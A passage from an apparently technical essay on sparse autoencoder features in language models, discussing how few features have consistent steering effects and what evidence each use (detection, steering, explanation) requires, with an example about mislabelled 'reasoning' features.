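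Few features had consistent effects. Of the 239 selections of features for the four tasks, only three had effects in a single direction, and three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 fitted none of the method's categories. Hoang and colleagues also analysed features involved in recalling the country of a city, which one might expect to act more uniformly. Only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects in a single direction, while 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE design, had effects within a few dimensions.

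These counts depend on the method's cutoffs and come from one layer of one model. If a feature fits no category, that isn't evidence that its effects are random. But the copying example shows why this kind of variation should be common. A feature can do the same job on every prompt and still push the output towards a different word each time, so there may be no fixed direction for steering the model.

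### When a feature does not need to control the output

One can reply that many uses of a feature don't require it to control anything. A feature that reliably fires on harmful requests could help detect them even if the model's refusal depended on other features. A feature for Serbian Cyrillic can help describe what information a layer contains, even if later layers don't use the feature. It would be a mistake to reject either feature for these uses just because removing it has no effect.

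If a feature is used as an alarm, the relevant evidence is how often it misses harmful requests and how often it fires when there is none, measured on the kinds of text it will be used on. Using it for steering requires evidence from changing the feature and reading what the model then writes, including whether the text is still coherent. Using it to explain how the model reaches an answer requires evidence from removing the feature, both alone and together with others that might replace it.

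However, the reply does not excuse a wrong label. If a feature labelled "reasoning" actually responded to the word "wait", it would fire on a bus timetable that contained the word and miss a proof that didn't. It would fail to detect reasoning reliably, and its label would be inaccurate, even if amplifying it changed the model's behaviour.
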